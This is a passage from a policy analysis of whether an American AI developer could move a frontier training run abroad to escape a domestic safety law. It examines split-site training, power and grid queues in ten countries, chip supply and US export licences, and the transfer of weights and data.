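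The main demonstration is INTELLECT-2, for which Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI reports that generating answers took four times as much computing power as updating the weights. If a frontier run had the same ratio, four-fifths of its reinforcement learning computation could be done at sites far too small for pretraining, but the rest would still need a proper cluster. Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-3, a larger successor, at a single location, so a developer with a choice may prefer to use one site.

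### What splitting adds to each move

Splitting the run would help little if the developer had to move it within weeks. The Malaysian campus, Oracle's site in Indonesia and the part of Sines that was running in April 2026 add up to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, only 20 percent more than the Malaysian campus alone. The estimated DiLoCo penalty for three sites would cancel that gain. The developer would also have to change its training method mid-run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues added groups of chips to runs in progress without hurting quality, but their model had only 2 billion parameters and they had designed the runs for this from the start.

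A better option for a developer in the reinforcement learning stage is to generate answers at small foreign sites and keep updating the weights at home. This is technically the easiest way to use foreign chips at short notice, but it is of limited use for avoiding a training-stage rule because the home site would still be training the model.

Splitting would help somewhat with the next run, within a year. If Sines reaches 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 as projected, it and the Malaysian campus could together complete a run about 2.8 times the size of the reference run in 100 days, after the DiLoCo penalty. The Malaysian campus alone could complete one 1.75 times the size in the same period. The two-site run would be about 1.6 times larger, which is how much frontier runs have been growing every three or four months. A run ten times the size of the reference run would still take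 about a year on the two sites, compared with 230 days at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

With several years to prepare, a developer could plan for splitting from the beginning, with matching chips and fiber between the sites. Adding the Malaysian and Portuguese sites to the one in Abu Dhabi in early 2028 would cut the time for that larger run from 165 days to about 135 with DiLoCo, or to 109 if the links were fast enough to avoid DiLoCo's penalty. A group of sites in one region might work better, because land fiber is cheap and each site could be smaller. Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus because it's simpler, and to link distant sites mainly when they can't get enough electricity in one place.

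## Power supply and how long it takes to get

Getting electricity to a new AI data center usually takes longer than constructing its buildings. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the fastest of ten countries that researchers have compared, but a new site there still takes almost two years to go from approval to its first working chips, about as long as in the United States. A developer that wants to train abroad within a year therefore has to use a site that already has power or will get it soon. Such sites are becoming harder to add, since Norway and Denmark stopped offering grid capacity to new data centers in November 2026.

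### From application to electricity

A developer that wants grid power first applies to the local grid operator, whose engineers study whether the system can safely carry the new load and which lines and substations would need upgrades. The International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that new power plants go through similar studies, so a surge in applications of either kind slows down both.

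Large projects in Texas, most of them data centers, were waiting for 63 GW of grid connections in December 2024 and more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state has never used more than 85 GW at once, so developers will probably never build most of these projects. *solving data center grid connection*, an online analysis by paczyzak, reports that data centers in Poland, Italy, Denmark and Finland have applied for more power than each country uses at its peak. Grid operators have trouble telling serious projects from speculative ones, partly because developers seek permits at several sites at once. Some operators now ask for large deposits or give priority to projects that are ready to build, and both changes should help a rich AI company.

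The next wait is for transformers, which a large site needs to convert the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level it can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the IEA puts the average wait at two to three years. In North America the wait can reach five years, compared with about one year before the pandemic, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

New transmission lines can take even longer. In India, a typical line between states takes 30 to 36 months, and disputes over land often add years. A line meant to bring power from South Korea's east coast to the Seoul region by 2019 is eight years behind schedule. If a region is short of power plants, the developer may also have to wait for new ones. In the United States in 2024, getting approval to connect a new plant took a median of 30 months, and starting operation took another 35 months.

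A well-chosen site avoids much of this. A data center next to an existing power plant with spare output, for example, may need only a substation and a short line. A developer can also offer to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the American and European Union grids could take about 110 GW of new data centers if those sites cut their demand 1 percent of the time, which for a 100-day training run would be one day. Training suits this arrangement better than serving customers does, because a developer can save a checkpoint, pause the run and resume later.

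### Gas turbines as a bridge

Many American developers avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, usually with gas turbines or engines. Most plan to switch to the grid when the connection is ready and keep the generators as backup. The Colossus complex in Memphis used about 460 MW of turbines before part of its grid connection was complete.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that obtaining the equipment takes one to two years in the United States, and that on-site power can let a site start operating a year or more sooner. But industry analysts told them that turbines of 50 MW or more take at least two to three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. The IEA puts the wait for gas turbines at around five years. Smaller turbines are easier to get, though their supply is tightening too.

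A site that runs only on turbines also needs spare ones. Each turbine is available for 85 to 95 percent of the year, while data centers typically aim for at least 99.999 percent, or about five minutes of interruption a year. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more to get close to that. A site used only for training could probably manage with fewer, since a run can survive interruptions, but every outage would leave expensive chips idle.

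Training also makes on-site power harder because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so demand can jump almost instantly. In one case the IEA cites, demand from a block of a data center used for AI training rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A running turbine typically needs about a minute to change its output by half its capacity, so the site needs batteries to cover the difference.

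*Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), reports that developers have planned 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centers. Satellite tracking in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* indicates that they had cleared land or begun construction for only about one-fifth of the projects. Almost all such projects are in the United States, largely because gas is cheaper there than in Europe. A developer that moved to Europe would usually give up on-site gas, the fastest route to power.

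### Estimates for ten countries

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues published estimates of time to power for a 100 MW data center in ten countries. For each country, they averaged how long a site would take if it started on gas turbines and how long it would take if it waited for the grid. They measured from when a company announced a project or began construction, by which time it normally has its main permits, to when the first chips were running.

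The American estimate has the best evidence. Epoch AI's database contained 23 American sites, 20 of them with known start dates. Sites with on-site power took 13 months on average, and sites on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues had grown and the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. The average of the two adjusted figures is 24 months.

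Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate but only moderate to low confidence in the others, which they describe as subjective judgments informed by a few projects. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two data centers built by one company. Their UAE figure is partly a forecast because it depends largely on Stargate UAE, which is still under construction.

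The table adds the year the researchers allow for a site to grow from its first chips to the full 100 MW. It also includes grid queues they compiled from the IEA and local reporting.

| Country | First chips running | Full 100 MW running | Reported grid queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | 34 months | no figure |
| United States | 24 months | 36 months | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in northern Virginia |
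| United Kingdom | 34 months | 46 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | 52 months | no figure |
| Germany | 42 months | 54 months | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | not estimated | not estimated | up to 10 years |
| Japan (Kanto, the Tokyo region) | not estimated | not estimated | more than 5 years |
| Spain | not estimated | not estimated | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia | not estimated | not estimated | under 3 years |
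| Italy | not estimated | not estimated | under 3 years |

The estimated times to power for Britain and Germany are much shorter than the queues there because half of each estimate assumes on-site gas. Few European data centers have used on-site gas so far, so the European estimates are probably too short for most projects.

The estimates also leave out the search for a site and the early work on land and permits. A large company can often skip that stage by buying a prepared site from a specialist firm, but a developer in a hurry may not find one big enough. A frontier run also needs more than 100 MW, since finishing the reference run in 100 days would take about 280 MW of IT power, even with efficient chips.

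The 22-month figure for the UAE doesn't account for the war between the United States and Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports and may make it harder to recruit engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a short war would add six months and a prolonged one would add a year. The UAE would then take 28 or 34 months, longer than the United States in both cases.

### The fastest sites so far

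Some companies have built much faster than these averages. OpenAI had the first 147 MW of Stargate Abilene in Texas running in 13 months. Amazon announced its New Carlisle site in April 2024, and the site now has 1,037 MW of IT power, so its first gigawatt took less than 32 months.

The best foreign projects are almost as fast. In Epoch AI's median projection, Stargate UAE completes its first phase, 1.4 GW including cooling, in January 2028, about two and a half years after construction began, or in the third quarter of 2027 in an optimistic case. The Nusajaya campus in Malaysia added an estimated 420 MW of IT power between the end of 2024 and October 2026, although some of the work must have started earlier.

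Elsewhere, large projects can take far longer. The data center company Colt began operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. Those six years include early planning, so they overstate the contrast with Abilene. In Northumberland, England, a 720 MW campus is due to start operating in 2030 and be completed in 2036, according to permit filings.

### Spare power in the UAE and northern Norway

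The UAE can supply power quickly mainly because officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority. A developer in the United States may have to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the UAE's speed could cause outages if planners do not strengthen the grid in time.

Government priority can't create unlimited electricity, however. The Gulf states together generated about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023. A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses

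1 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 TWh

or about 1 percent of that total. The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned data centers in the Middle East, which would need roughly 11 percent if they ran at full power. One gigawatt-scale site is therefore manageable, but several would require new power plants. Air conditioning makes this harder, because it pushes Gulf demand to its peak in summer, and a power plant that has spare output only in winter can't supply a data center all year.

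Northern Norway has spare electricity because its mountains and rivers suit hydropower, few people live there, and the transmission lines to the south can't carry all of the surplus. A data center in the north can use that power without relying on those lines. This is part of the appeal of Narvik, where developers planned an initial 230 MW for Stargate Norway. A gigawatt would be much harder to supply. It would use about 6 percent of Norway's annual generation of roughly 150 TWh, and probably most or all of what the north can spare. Hydropower output also falls in dry years.

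A large national power supply is little help to a data center where the local lines are full. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects the data center demand of six large technology companies in 2030 as a share of each region's total generation. The share approaches half in Ireland but stays below 10 percent in Texas, Japan and Australia. Despite Japan's low share, a data center near Tokyo faces a queue of more than five years for power.

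### Moratoriums at home and abroad

Opposition to data centers in the United States gives companies a reason to build abroad that is unrelated to AI safety rules. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large data centers. Its governor's executive order covers projects above 50 MW (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*) and lasts a year (Hale, 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*). On December 2, a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to the governor's desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

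Other states have been slower to act. Data Center Watch counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers, and Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Cities and counties have gone further. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, 46 of them in favor of tighter controls (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). In October, the city council of Memphis, the home of Colossus 2, passed a 135-day pause after a proposed 18-month pause failed in a tied vote.

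These measures are more likely to move data centers within the country than to drive them abroad. A company that can't build in New York can build in Texas, which has one of the country's faster grid connection processes. A national moratorium, by contrast, would leave foreign sites as the only place for new construction. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it unlikely to take effect.

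Several possible host countries have tighter limits than most American states. On November 9, Norway's grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for new data centers until August 1, 2027 at the latest, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026). It also paused pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid, as a very large site might need to do.

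Denmark's grid operator, Energinet, announced on November 30 that it had no room for new data centers. It had already connected or signed agreements with 2 GW of data centers, and its acting chief executive could not promise a solution soon (Børding, 2026, *Energinet slår fast*). The block will last until Energinet expands the grid or introduces new types of connection (Green, 2026, *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now*). The government had already decided to put large data centers at the back of the queue from October 12 (ServerNews, 2026, *Дания одобрила «чрезвычайный план» для электросетей*). Developers of some rejected projects were looking into on-site gas instead (Martini, 2026, *»Det vil være en katastrofe«*).

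Europe's older data center hubs are little better. Euronews (2026) reports a de facto moratorium in Dublin until 2028 and says the Netherlands and Frankfurt are effectively closed to new connections until at least 2030. The IEA's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) puts the average wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The IEA expects Spain and Finland to become new hubs, although Finland also has more applications than it could ever connect.

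Asia is more mixed. Singapore has ended a pause on new data centers that began in 2019, but a recent call for applications covered only 200 MW. Malaysia still offers incentives to AI data centers, and its grid queue is shorter than those in most of Europe. Malaysia and the UAE look like two of the more realistic places for a large new site.

### The earliest dates for training abroad

To move a training run within weeks, the developer would have to use a foreign cluster that is already running, because no new power supply could be ready in time.

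A move within a year would also depend on projects that are well under way. Even if a developer matched Abilene's 13 months, a site announced in December 2026 would not start until January 2028, with only 147 MW. The planned expansion at Sines in Portugal could be ready by the end of September 2027. Stargate UAE would be ready in time only in Epoch AI's optimistic case, and the median date is about a month too late. The pauses in Norway and Denmark make any site with an existing connection agreement more valuable, and probably harder for a newcomer to obtain.

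A developer could get the power to build abroad within several years, but not on short notice in most places. If the estimates are right, a 100 MW site approved in December 2026 would have its first chips running around October 2028 in the UAE, October 2029 in the United Kingdom and June 2030 in Germany. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, sooner than a typical new site could open in any of the five countries with published estimates above. A developer could gain time by starting while Congress was still debating the bill.

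Getting power sooner is, on its own, a weak reason to move a training run out of the United States. The UAE's advantage is two months, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, and even a short war would erase it.

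## Chip supply and export licences

A developer moving a training run abroad needs a supplier that can deliver chips to the foreign data center, and the shipper may need a US export licence. For an American company, finding the chips is now usually harder than getting permission to ship them, because US rules don't require it to get a licence for most of the places it would consider.

### Why new chips are scarce

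An AI chip consists of a processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a packaging plant joins into one unit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors and packages nearly all the leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the HBM. A shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a think-tank study, found shortages at every step of AI chip production in March 2026. Most of the newest AI chips use 3-nanometer production, and TSMC's chief executive had said customers wanted three times as much of it as the company could supply. Some customers reportedly offered double the usual price. Memory makers had sold all their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2026, and Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity for the year.

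Nvidia's backlog suggests that a developer placing a large new order in March 2026 could not count on delivery before 2028 unless Nvidia moved it ahead of other customers. In late 2025 the company reportedly had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips, the generation it was then delivering. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, predicted at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2027, and said Nvidia would still fall short of demand.

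Memory will probably stay scarce for a while. SK Hynix and Micron are building new plants for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but none will reach mass production before 2027. IFP expected the shortage of DRAM, the type of memory that makes up HBM, to last beyond 2026.

The shortage is less of an obstacle for a company that already has chips on order, since it can have them delivered to Portugal instead of Texas. But this leaves fewer chips for its sites at home.

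Older chips are easier to get. IFP estimated that Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock in March 2026. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so about 334,000 of them, roughly a third of that stock, could complete the reference run in 100 days. But Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million, so the stock may not have lasted. Older chips also need more electricity for the same work. The 334,000 H200s would draw about 430 MW, compared with about 280 MW for newer chips, and few foreign sites have 430 MW to spare.

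### Who controls the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Those two developers would therefore need a cloud company's agreement to put most of their computing power abroad, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could decide for themselves.

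Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, which are harder to find abroad than Nvidia's. Nvidia sells to cloud companies and governments around the world, while Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centers and rent them out. A developer can therefore generally use them in another country only if Google or Amazon has built there. Supply is also tight. Amazon said in February 2026 that customers would claim almost all of its Trainium3 supply by mid-year, and Google said that even its eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use.

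Moving a run to a foreign Nvidia cluster, such as the one at Nusajaya in Malaysia, would affect Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic would have to adapt its software if the run had been on Trainium, although it already rents Nvidia chips at Colossus 1. It also planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, and it could in principle put its own chips in another company's building abroad.

### How the licensing system works

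The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use.

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, this is

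989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main category of controlled chips, as BIS defined it in 2023, starts at a total processing performance of 4,800. Any chip a developer would choose for a frontier run, including Google's and Amazon's, is far above that. The controls also cover chips made in other countries with American technology, such as TSMC's. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote the rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

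The table shows how the destination rules stood in December 2026.

| Destination | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Portugal and most other close US allies | No | Chinese-owned buyers still need one |
| United Arab Emirates | Not for the government, US companies, G42 or other approved firms | Other buyers must apply |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for companies headquartered in the United States | Exempt shipments require reports |
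| Saudi Arabia | Yes | US companies need one too |
| China | Yes | Case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level |

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed this in guidance on May 31, 2026 (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

The exporter, usually the company that sells the chips or servers, applies for the licence, but an owner that moves its own chips must apply itself. Officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. Under US regulations, the government should decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, but time spent seeking assurances from a foreign government does not count towards that limit. An application for a large and politically sensitive shipment can therefore take much longer.

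Licences can carry detailed conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to US customers. The buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. Applicants must show that their exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.

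### From the diffusion framework to the November 2026 rule

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a much broader system, the AI diffusion framework, which required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world but exempted a small group of close allies and capped shipments to more than 120 other countries. American cloud companies that wanted general permission to build overseas had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group, as Gayed (2026) notes in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter hostile to the framework.

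The limits on cloud companies would have directly hindered moving frontier training abroad, but the government never enforced them. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies unsure which parts still mattered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the earlier rule on November 19, 2026. Its replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while BIS collects comments until January 19, 2027. The new rule added the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Malaysia is a clear concern. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024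 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Under the exemption for American companies, OpenAI or Google could still ship chips to Johor Bahru without a licence. The exporter would have to report the shipments, monthly according to Gayed, so the US government would know about them. It is less clear that the exemption covers chips that a foreign cloud company buys to rent to an American developer.

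The rule also changed how the government treats remote use. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is

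12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

which would take about a century to complete the reference run.

American developers can still rent chips abroad freely, and the new limit might help them find space. A data center that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future chip purchases. If Chinese companies rent part of the Nusajaya campus, some of that capacity could become available in early 2027. But those companies might keep much of it, because the rule exempts recommendation systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

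### Controls on weights, then and now

The diffusion framework contained the first US export controls specific to AI weights. They covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of the reference run's total. Sending such weights outside the allied group would generally have required a licence, and a companion provision covered some weights trained in other countries with American chips.

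BIS never enforced these controls either, and it deleted them in November 2026. No US export rule now specifically targets AI weights, although general bans on assisting foreign weapons programs and dealing with sanctioned parties still apply. A developer can therefore copy a checkpoint from Texas to Portugal without an export licence. If Congress wanted to prevent a company from moving a run already under way, restoring a control on weights would be more useful than tightening the rules on chips, because the chips would already be in the foreign data center.

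### How long the Gulf licences took

The best recent examples of large foreign projects that had to wait for American licences are in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW, as part of a wider deal on technology and investment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power would be reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced a similar partnership with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company.

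| Date | Step | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | Nvidia and Humain announce their partnership | 18,000 GB300s at first, several hundred thousand over five years |
| May 15, 2025 | The two presidents unveil the Abu Dhabi campus | Enough for 1 GW in the first phase |
| September 2025 | Microsoft receives licences for its data centers in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip |
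| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department authorizes sales to G42 and Humain | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s each |
| July 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the requirement for approved buyers in the UAE | No stated limit |

G42 and Humain each waited about six months from the public announcement to their November authorizations, which came with security and reporting requirements. The authorized quantities were also small compared with the plans. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s. That is 4 percent of the capacity Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE in early 2028, and these chips would take just over a year to complete the reference run.

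The UAE got much easier access to American AI chips in July 2026, 14 months after the unveiling. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran. The country became the first Arab state in the group with America's most trusted export status (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*, 2026). The department also promised to favorably review applications involving the Emirati investment firm MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify about its security risks (CNBC, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

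These gaps are a rough guide to how long a developer would wait. Public announcements often come before formal applications, and the two governments were also negotiating over investment and security. Construction in Abu Dhabi continued throughout, so the wait may not have delayed the site's opening. But a developer with a finished building would have lost most of a year's training. Saudi Arabia has not received the same treatment as the UAE, so a company planning a Saudi site still has to allow for licences.

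### Shipping chips a company already owns

A developer facing a long queue for new chips might move the ones it already uses, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly couldn't do this because their cloud suppliers own the hardware. Even a company that owns its chips may have pledged them to lenders as collateral or share ownership with investors, who would probably want a say before the chips left the country.

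Export licences would be a small problem in most cases. An American company could send its own chips to Norway, Portugal, Malaysia or the UAE without one, but would need one for Saudi Arabia.

Transport would be easy. Each rack of Nvidia's recent systems holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and provides around 180 H100-equivalents. To complete the reference run in 100 days, a developer would need about 1,860 racks, or 2,600 tonnes of equipment. A large cargo plane can carry around 100 tonnes, so the cluster would need about 26 flights, or perhaps twice as many after packing.

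Taking the cluster apart and rebuilding it would take longer. Technicians would have to drain the cooling system, disconnect many thousands of cables and pack the racks, then reverse the process and test everything at the other end. Epoch AI says installing newly delivered chips and getting them running can take weeks or months. xAI said training at Colossus 1 started 19 days after the first rack arrived, but it had prepared the building specifically for those machines.

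The chips are idle during the transfer. This cluster could finish the reference run in 100 days, so a two-month transfer would lose the developer enough computing time to complete 60 percent of that run. For a run already under way, the delay might be worse than complying with the rule.

The developer would also need an empty building with about 280 MW of power and the right cooling. Anyone who owns such a building has probably ordered chips for it. If those chips were late, shipping chips already installed in the United States could make sense. Otherwise it would be simpler to redirect new chips before anyone unpacked them.

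### Licences as leverage over a move

Where a licence is needed, the US government can block a move or set terms for it. Officials could, for example, approve chips for a foreign site only if every developer that trained there followed American training-stage rules. No licence is publicly known to include such a condition, but the limits on who may use the Abu Dhabi campus are a step in that direction.

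The November 2026 rule suggests that this leverage could continue after the chips are exported. If a foreign data center starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator now needs a licence, even if the original export was legal. BIS could try to write a similar rule for data centers that host American developers avoiding a safety law. It would have to argue that such training threatened national security or foreign policy interests, and the rule might be challenged in court. Morrison Foerster already calls some of the agency's claims about earlier data center arrangements contestable.

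BIS can also act quickly. It filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. BIS could end the exemption for American companies in Malaysia just as fast. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Host governments have reasons to cooperate. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Two days after the text became public, Malaysia said its data centers must comply with the American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021 and would lose a lot if it stopped receiving new chips.

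Export licences give the United States the least leverage over chips that are already abroad. About 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, and an American developer can rent them without a licence. A move within weeks would use those chips, so the current export rules would not stop it.

Exempt destinations are another weakness. Portugal and the UAE are the most likely places for a large amount of new foreign capacity in the next 15 months, and an American company needs no licence to ship chips to either. BIS could change that, but it justifies the current list by the risk that chips will reach China, and that reason would be hard to apply to Portugal. The UAE is more complicated because G42 may come under US law more directly. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) reports that G42 plans to become an American company, which could give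 the US a firmer legal hold on the probable owner of Stargate UAE's chips even though it no longer needs licences.

The government also has to want to use its leverage, and recent policy has mostly favored exports. In under two years the Trump administration dropped the worldwide caps, allowed some H200 sales to China and opened the UAE to approved buyers. The main exception is the November rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang. The rule targets Chinese companies and was written to avoid affecting American ones.

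A change in export policy would pose the greatest risk to a developer planning to use a foreign site for several years. The developer would need new chips every year or two to keep up with competitors at home, and a future administration could refuse to license any of those deliveries.

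## Transferring data, weights and software

Copying a training run to a foreign cluster takes less than a day on a fast link, unless the training data includes a lot of video. Getting the run to work properly there probably takes a week or two if the new cluster has the same chips, and several months if the chips come from a different company.

### File sizes and transfer times

The reference model has 2 trillion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take up 4 TB. A full checkpoint, which the developer needs to resume training, typically also holds a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages that the optimizer uses, at 4 bytes each:

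2 × 10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 2.8 × 10¹³ bytes

or 28 TB. Published figures are close to this 14 bytes per parameter. The developer Reflection AI trained a 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, whose pretraining checkpoint took up 7.7 TB, or about 15 bytes per parameter, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A storage benchmark that OpenSFS (2026) describes works out at 13 bytes for a 405-billion-parameter model, and Lockwood, in *storage for LLM training*, gives 16 as a rule of thumb. Beam's checkpoints were almost twice as large during reinforcement learning, at 14.5 TB. At that ratio, the reference model's would be 58 TB.

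The 83 trillion tokens of text take up about 330 TB if the developer stores each token as a 4-byte number. Images and video take far more space. Developers don't publish how much of either they use, so the 20 petabytes (PB) in the table is an assumption for a run that relies heavily on video.

| Files | Size | 100 Gbps, fully used | 78 Gbps | 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 TB | 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 32 seconds |
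| Full checkpoint | 28 TB | 37 minutes | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Text | 330 TB | 7 hours | 9 hours | 44 minutes |
| Images and video | 20 PB | 18.5 days | 24 days | 1.9 days |

The 78 Gbps column uses the speed of a real transfer. In 2025, engineers from the ITER fusion project sent 176 TB from Marseille to San Diego over a 100 Gbps link in just under five and a half hours, according to the American research network ESnet (2026). Computer Weekly's *CSC, Surf and Nokia achieve 1.2 Tbps data transfer in supercomputer trial* describes a faster test, in which Dutch and Finnish research centers sent data from disk to disk over 3,500 km at 1.2 Tbps.

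A developer can buy this kind of capacity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells dedicated connections of up to 400 Gbps. TeleGeography's *400G* reports growing demand for leased 400 Gbps links, but fewer sales in Asia and across the Pacific than on other major routes. Four 100 Gbps links cost only slightly more than one 400 Gbps link, so a developer moving to Malaysia could lease several smaller links instead.

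The developer could also start training once the first batches of data arrive and transfer the rest during the run. A 100-day run uses the text at an average of 0.3 Gbps and the 20 PB of images and video at about 19 Gbps.

Cloud transfer fees are small. Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists $0.05 per gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) from North America to Europe and $0.11 to the Middle East. At those rates, sending the checkpoint costs about $1,300 to Europe or $2,900 to the Middle East, and sending the text costs $15,000 to Europe or $34,000 to the Middle East. Sending 20 PB costs $0.9 million or $2 million, though a customer sending that much would probably negotiate a discount.

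A developer could also bring drives to one of Amazon's upload sites, where AWS charges by the hour for each 100 Gbps port, with no charge for the amount of data transferred. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS launches data transfer terminals* gives a launch price of $500 per port-hour from the United States to the EU. At that price, the 20 PB transfer would cost about $220,000.

### Training data in suitcases

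In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases. The drives held 80 TB of training data, according to Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal report, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. The Malaysian government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

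The engineers flew because they thought an internet transfer could take months. They must have expected a connection far slower than 100 Gbps, which would move 80 TB in less than two hours. A two-month transfer would average about 0.12 Gbps. With the same amount of data on each drive, the reference run's text would fill about 250 drives, or 17 suitcases.

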